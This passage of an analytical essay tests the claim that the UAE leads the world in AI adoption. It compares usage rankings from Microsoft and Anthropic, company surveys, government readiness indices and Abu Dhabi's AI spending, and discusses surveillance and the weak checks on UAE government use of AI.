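Anthropic's September 2025 ranking of countries by Claude use per capita put Israel first, followed by Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. In the February 2026 data, Australia came seventh, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada, according to the news aggregator NeuronFeed. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that the next edition put Australia first, with more than six times the use its population would predict. In September 2026, *Anthropic will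 open its Singapore office in October* (Ang, 2026) reported that Singapore ranked second out of 121 countries.

Microsoft and Anthropic can both be right, because Microsoft counts how many people use AI and Anthropic measures how much it is used. For example, if 73 of the 100 people in one country each have 10 conversations a month with an AI, they have 730 in total. If 41 of the 100 people in another country each have 40, they have 1,640. The second country has a little over half as many users but more than twice as much use. The user numbers in this example are close to Microsoft's percentages for the UAE and Australia, but the conversation numbers are invented.

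Claude is also only one product, and programmers use it heavily, so a country can use a lot of AI but little Claude. Australia's jump from seventh place to first in a few months probably reflected Claude's growing popularity there more than growth in overall AI use, since Microsoft's figure for Australia rose by only about one point between the first and second quarters of 2026.

Microsoft's count is the better guide to "adoption" in the usual sense because it covers many products and counts each person once. But Altman counted tokens to impress the ADIPEC audience with AI's growth, and a country with fewer but heavier users could easily be ahead of the UAE by that measure.

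Adoption figures for Altman's own product, ChatGPT, don't clearly support him either. The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report placed the UAE in the top ten, according to Ata's Gulf News article, *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*. The UAE probably wasn't first, because Gulf News would likely have said so in the headline.

The countries ranked above the UAE may be very small. Misra and colleagues note that an earlier World Bank ranking, based on visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user, put Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because of a few heavy users. If the 2026 ranking has the same weakness, the UAE may be near the top once very small countries are excluded.

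### Companies that have tried AI and companies that rely on it

Surveys of AI use by companies give very different results depending on whom they ask and how. Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one business function. A company could count as using AI if its marketing team drafted emails with a chatbot. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, includes many more small firms and found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Denmark had the highest share, at 42%.

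Neither survey shows how many companies rely on AI. IBM's Global AI Adoption Index came a little closer, because it separated companies that had deployed AI from those that were only exploring it. In November 2023, IT staff reported active deployment at 59% of large companies in India, 58% in the UAE, 53% in Singapore and 26% in France.

IBM surveyed 2,342 people in about 15 markets, so a gap of even five points means very little, but the UAE was clearly in the leading group. The survey is three years old, covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees, and comes from a company that sells AI. It also counts slightly against Altman's word "consistently", since the UAE was level with India a year after ChatGPT's launch.

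There seems to be no official figure for the UAE that is comparable with Eurostat's. Microsoft's ranking can't fill the gap, because countries can do well on one kind of measure and badly on the other. Denmark came only 22nd in Microsoft's ranking for the first quarter of 2026, with 31.2% of working-age people using AI, yet its companies lead the EU. (Part of the difference may come from the way Microsoft treats countries where few people share data.)

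The use of AI agents would be a better test, since giving an agent real work is a bigger step for a company than letting its staff try a chatbot. *UAE among global leaders in AI agent adoption, analysis shows* (Combs, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a study that placed the UAE among the leaders. But the study covered only eight countries, so it can't show which country is first in the world. The article's summary also describes the study as a comparison of technology acceptance, and people can accept AI agents without using them.

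Altman was cautious about companies' adoption of AI when he spoke to a bank's conference in Sydney in May 2026. Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models were "incredibly smart" but that economic adoption was "still very early". The exception was coding tools, whose spread he called one of the fastest serious adoptions of a technology by businesses that he had seen, though he said nobody had a playbook for introducing them across a whole company. On whether AI was raising productivity, he said it would take a bit longer, and he would be more concerned if people were still asking in a year.

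He was talking about the economy in general, so this doesn't contradict what he said in Abu Dhabi five months later. The UAE can be ahead while every country is at an early stage. But a lead at that stage is easier to lose, and it shows only that companies have started early, not that they have gained much from AI.

### Rankings of governments

The UAE has ranked high on digital government, but not first. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, placed it 13th in its 2024 index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services, with the United States first and Singapore second. The United Nations' 2024 e-government survey ranked the UAE 11th out of 193 countries. Denmark came first, followed by Estonia and Singapore, and Saudi Arabia was sixth.

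Neither ranking measures how much AI governments use, so a government could do well on both without using any. Oxford Insights gives countries credit for a national AI strategy, technology companies, data and infrastructure. The UN averages scores for online services, telecommunications and education. Both editions came out before most of Abu Dhabi's recent projects, so the UAE may have moved up since.

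The UAE comes first on Microsoft's measure, which depends on people actually using AI, but came 13th on the readiness index, which gives credit for plans. Such rankings are often criticised for rewarding strategies rather than results, which would favour the UAE because it publishes many strategies. That criticism is fair for the readiness index, but if the UAE's reputation rested mostly on documents, one would expect it to rank higher there than on Microsoft's measure.

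The UAE compares less well with Estonia, which is too small for Microsoft's ranking but has put nearly all its public services online. In 2025, Estonia began introducing ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for education, in its upper secondary schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades. This plan for schools is more definite than the five-year agreement between Inception42 and OpenAI, and came a year earlier.

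### Abu Dhabi's and the federal government's plans

Abu Dhabi's plan to become an "AI-native" government has a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027. The emirate wants to automate all its government processes, introduce more than 200 AI systems and move its computing to data centres it controls.

Abu Dhabi's budget comes to roughly $850 for each of the emirate's four million or so people. Singapore has committed over S$1 billion, or about $770 million, to public AI capabilities, Ang reported. That is about $125 a person. Abu Dhabi's budget also covers cloud computing and ordinary digital services, but that alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference.

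There is much less information about results. The food-import pilot is running, and TAMM, the emirate's app for government services, has an AI assistant, but neither fact shows how much time or money AI has saved. Abu Dhabi has about a year left to meet its deadline for becoming "AI-native". The term has no agreed definition, so the government will be largely free to decide whether it has succeeded.

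The federal government has a national AI strategy that runs to 2031. In 2025 it made AI a subject in state schools from kindergarten onwards and approved an office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The government also announced that year that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026.

Few governments would have tried the last two. They are good evidence of the UAE's forward-looking intentions, but weaker evidence that it is adopting AI in useful ways. Much of the time it takes to make a law goes into consulting the people it affects and arguing about what it should do, and a government that saves that time may end up with worse laws. The cabinet doesn't seem to have published what advice the AI system has given or whether ministers followed it.

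### A small, rich country of expatriates

About nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, and most came for work. Employers choose them, and anyone who loses a job usually has to leave unless they find another. The country is also rich and mostly urban, and has only about 11 million people. A sceptic could say that these facts explain its high rate of AI use, and that Altman was wrong to credit the government.

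Richer countries tend to use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's GDP per person and its share of AI users, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Anthropic (2026) also found that GDP per person explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries.

The UAE's wealth, small size and mostly foreign population probably don't fully explain its high share of AI users. Qatar, another Gulf state with a mostly foreign population, is smaller and has a higher GDP per person (about $80,000, compared with around $50,000 in the UAE), but its share is 43.5%, 30 points lower than the UAE's. In Kuwait, where most residents are also foreigners, the share was 17.7% in 2025. Norway, Ireland and Singapore are all richer than the UAE and also have lower shares. Misra and colleagues found that most rich countries fell between 25% and 45%, with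 the UAE and Singapore as outliers.

So something else about the UAE must matter, unless Microsoft's estimate is badly wrong. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* suggests that this is trust. About 67% of people in the UAE trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States, and the article attributes this higher trust to the country's early start. That is plausible, though people may also come to trust AI by using it.

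A better objection is that the UAE is small. China had more than 195 million AI users in 2025, when its share had reached 20%, while the UAE probably has six or seven million today. A technology spreads more easily through a few connected cities than through a country with hundreds of millions of villagers. Altman was ranking countries, and a small one can fairly come first, but Singapore, a rich city-state with many foreign workers, is a much more useful comparison than China or the United States. Microsoft also ranks the UAE ahead of Singapore, though the margin was negligible until the second half of 2025.

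### Fast government with few checks

Someone could agree that the UAE is ahead and still think Altman was wrong to admire it. The government can introduce AI quickly partly because few people can stop it. The UAE has no political parties. Voters choose half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, which can comment on laws but can't block them. The country's 2021 data protection law exempts government bodies that handle personal data, so residents have little legal protection if an agency puts their records into an AI system.

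The state also has a history of spying on its critics. In 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Later that year The New York Times reported that ToTok, a popular messaging app, was a tool for Emirati surveillance, and other reports linked the app to G42, now OpenAI's main partner in the country. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner whose phone was a spyware target in 2016, has been in prison since 2017. AI would make this kind of surveillance much cheaper, because a security agency would no longer need a person to read each message or watch each camera.

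The UAE and its defenders have responded to some of these criticisms. After the Reuters report, a minister said that the country was in a dangerous region and needed to protect itself, but did not target Americans or friendly countries. ToTok's founders denied that the app was for spying. In 2024 the government published an AI charter that calls for privacy and human oversight, and in Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot, officials remain responsible for the final decision. However, the charter is only a statement of principles, and residents can't sue the government for ignoring them.

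Democracies also make serious mistakes with automation, as defenders can point out. From 2015, Australia used an automated system known as Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing. But journalists and legal aid lawyers took up the victims' cases, the government conceded in court in 2019 that one of the debts was unlawful, and a royal commission later published a detailed account of what had gone wrong. It took too long, but the victims got their money back. If an Emirati agency made the same mistake, the people affected could complain to the agency, but a newspaper investigation or a public inquiry would be much less likely.

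This has little bearing on the 73.3% figure, since people in the UAE decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot. It matters more for the government's own programmes. Where courts or a legislature can stop a bad system, one that has run for several years has survived some scrutiny. Abu Dhabi's systems will face much less, so their continued use will give outsiders less evidence of how well they work.
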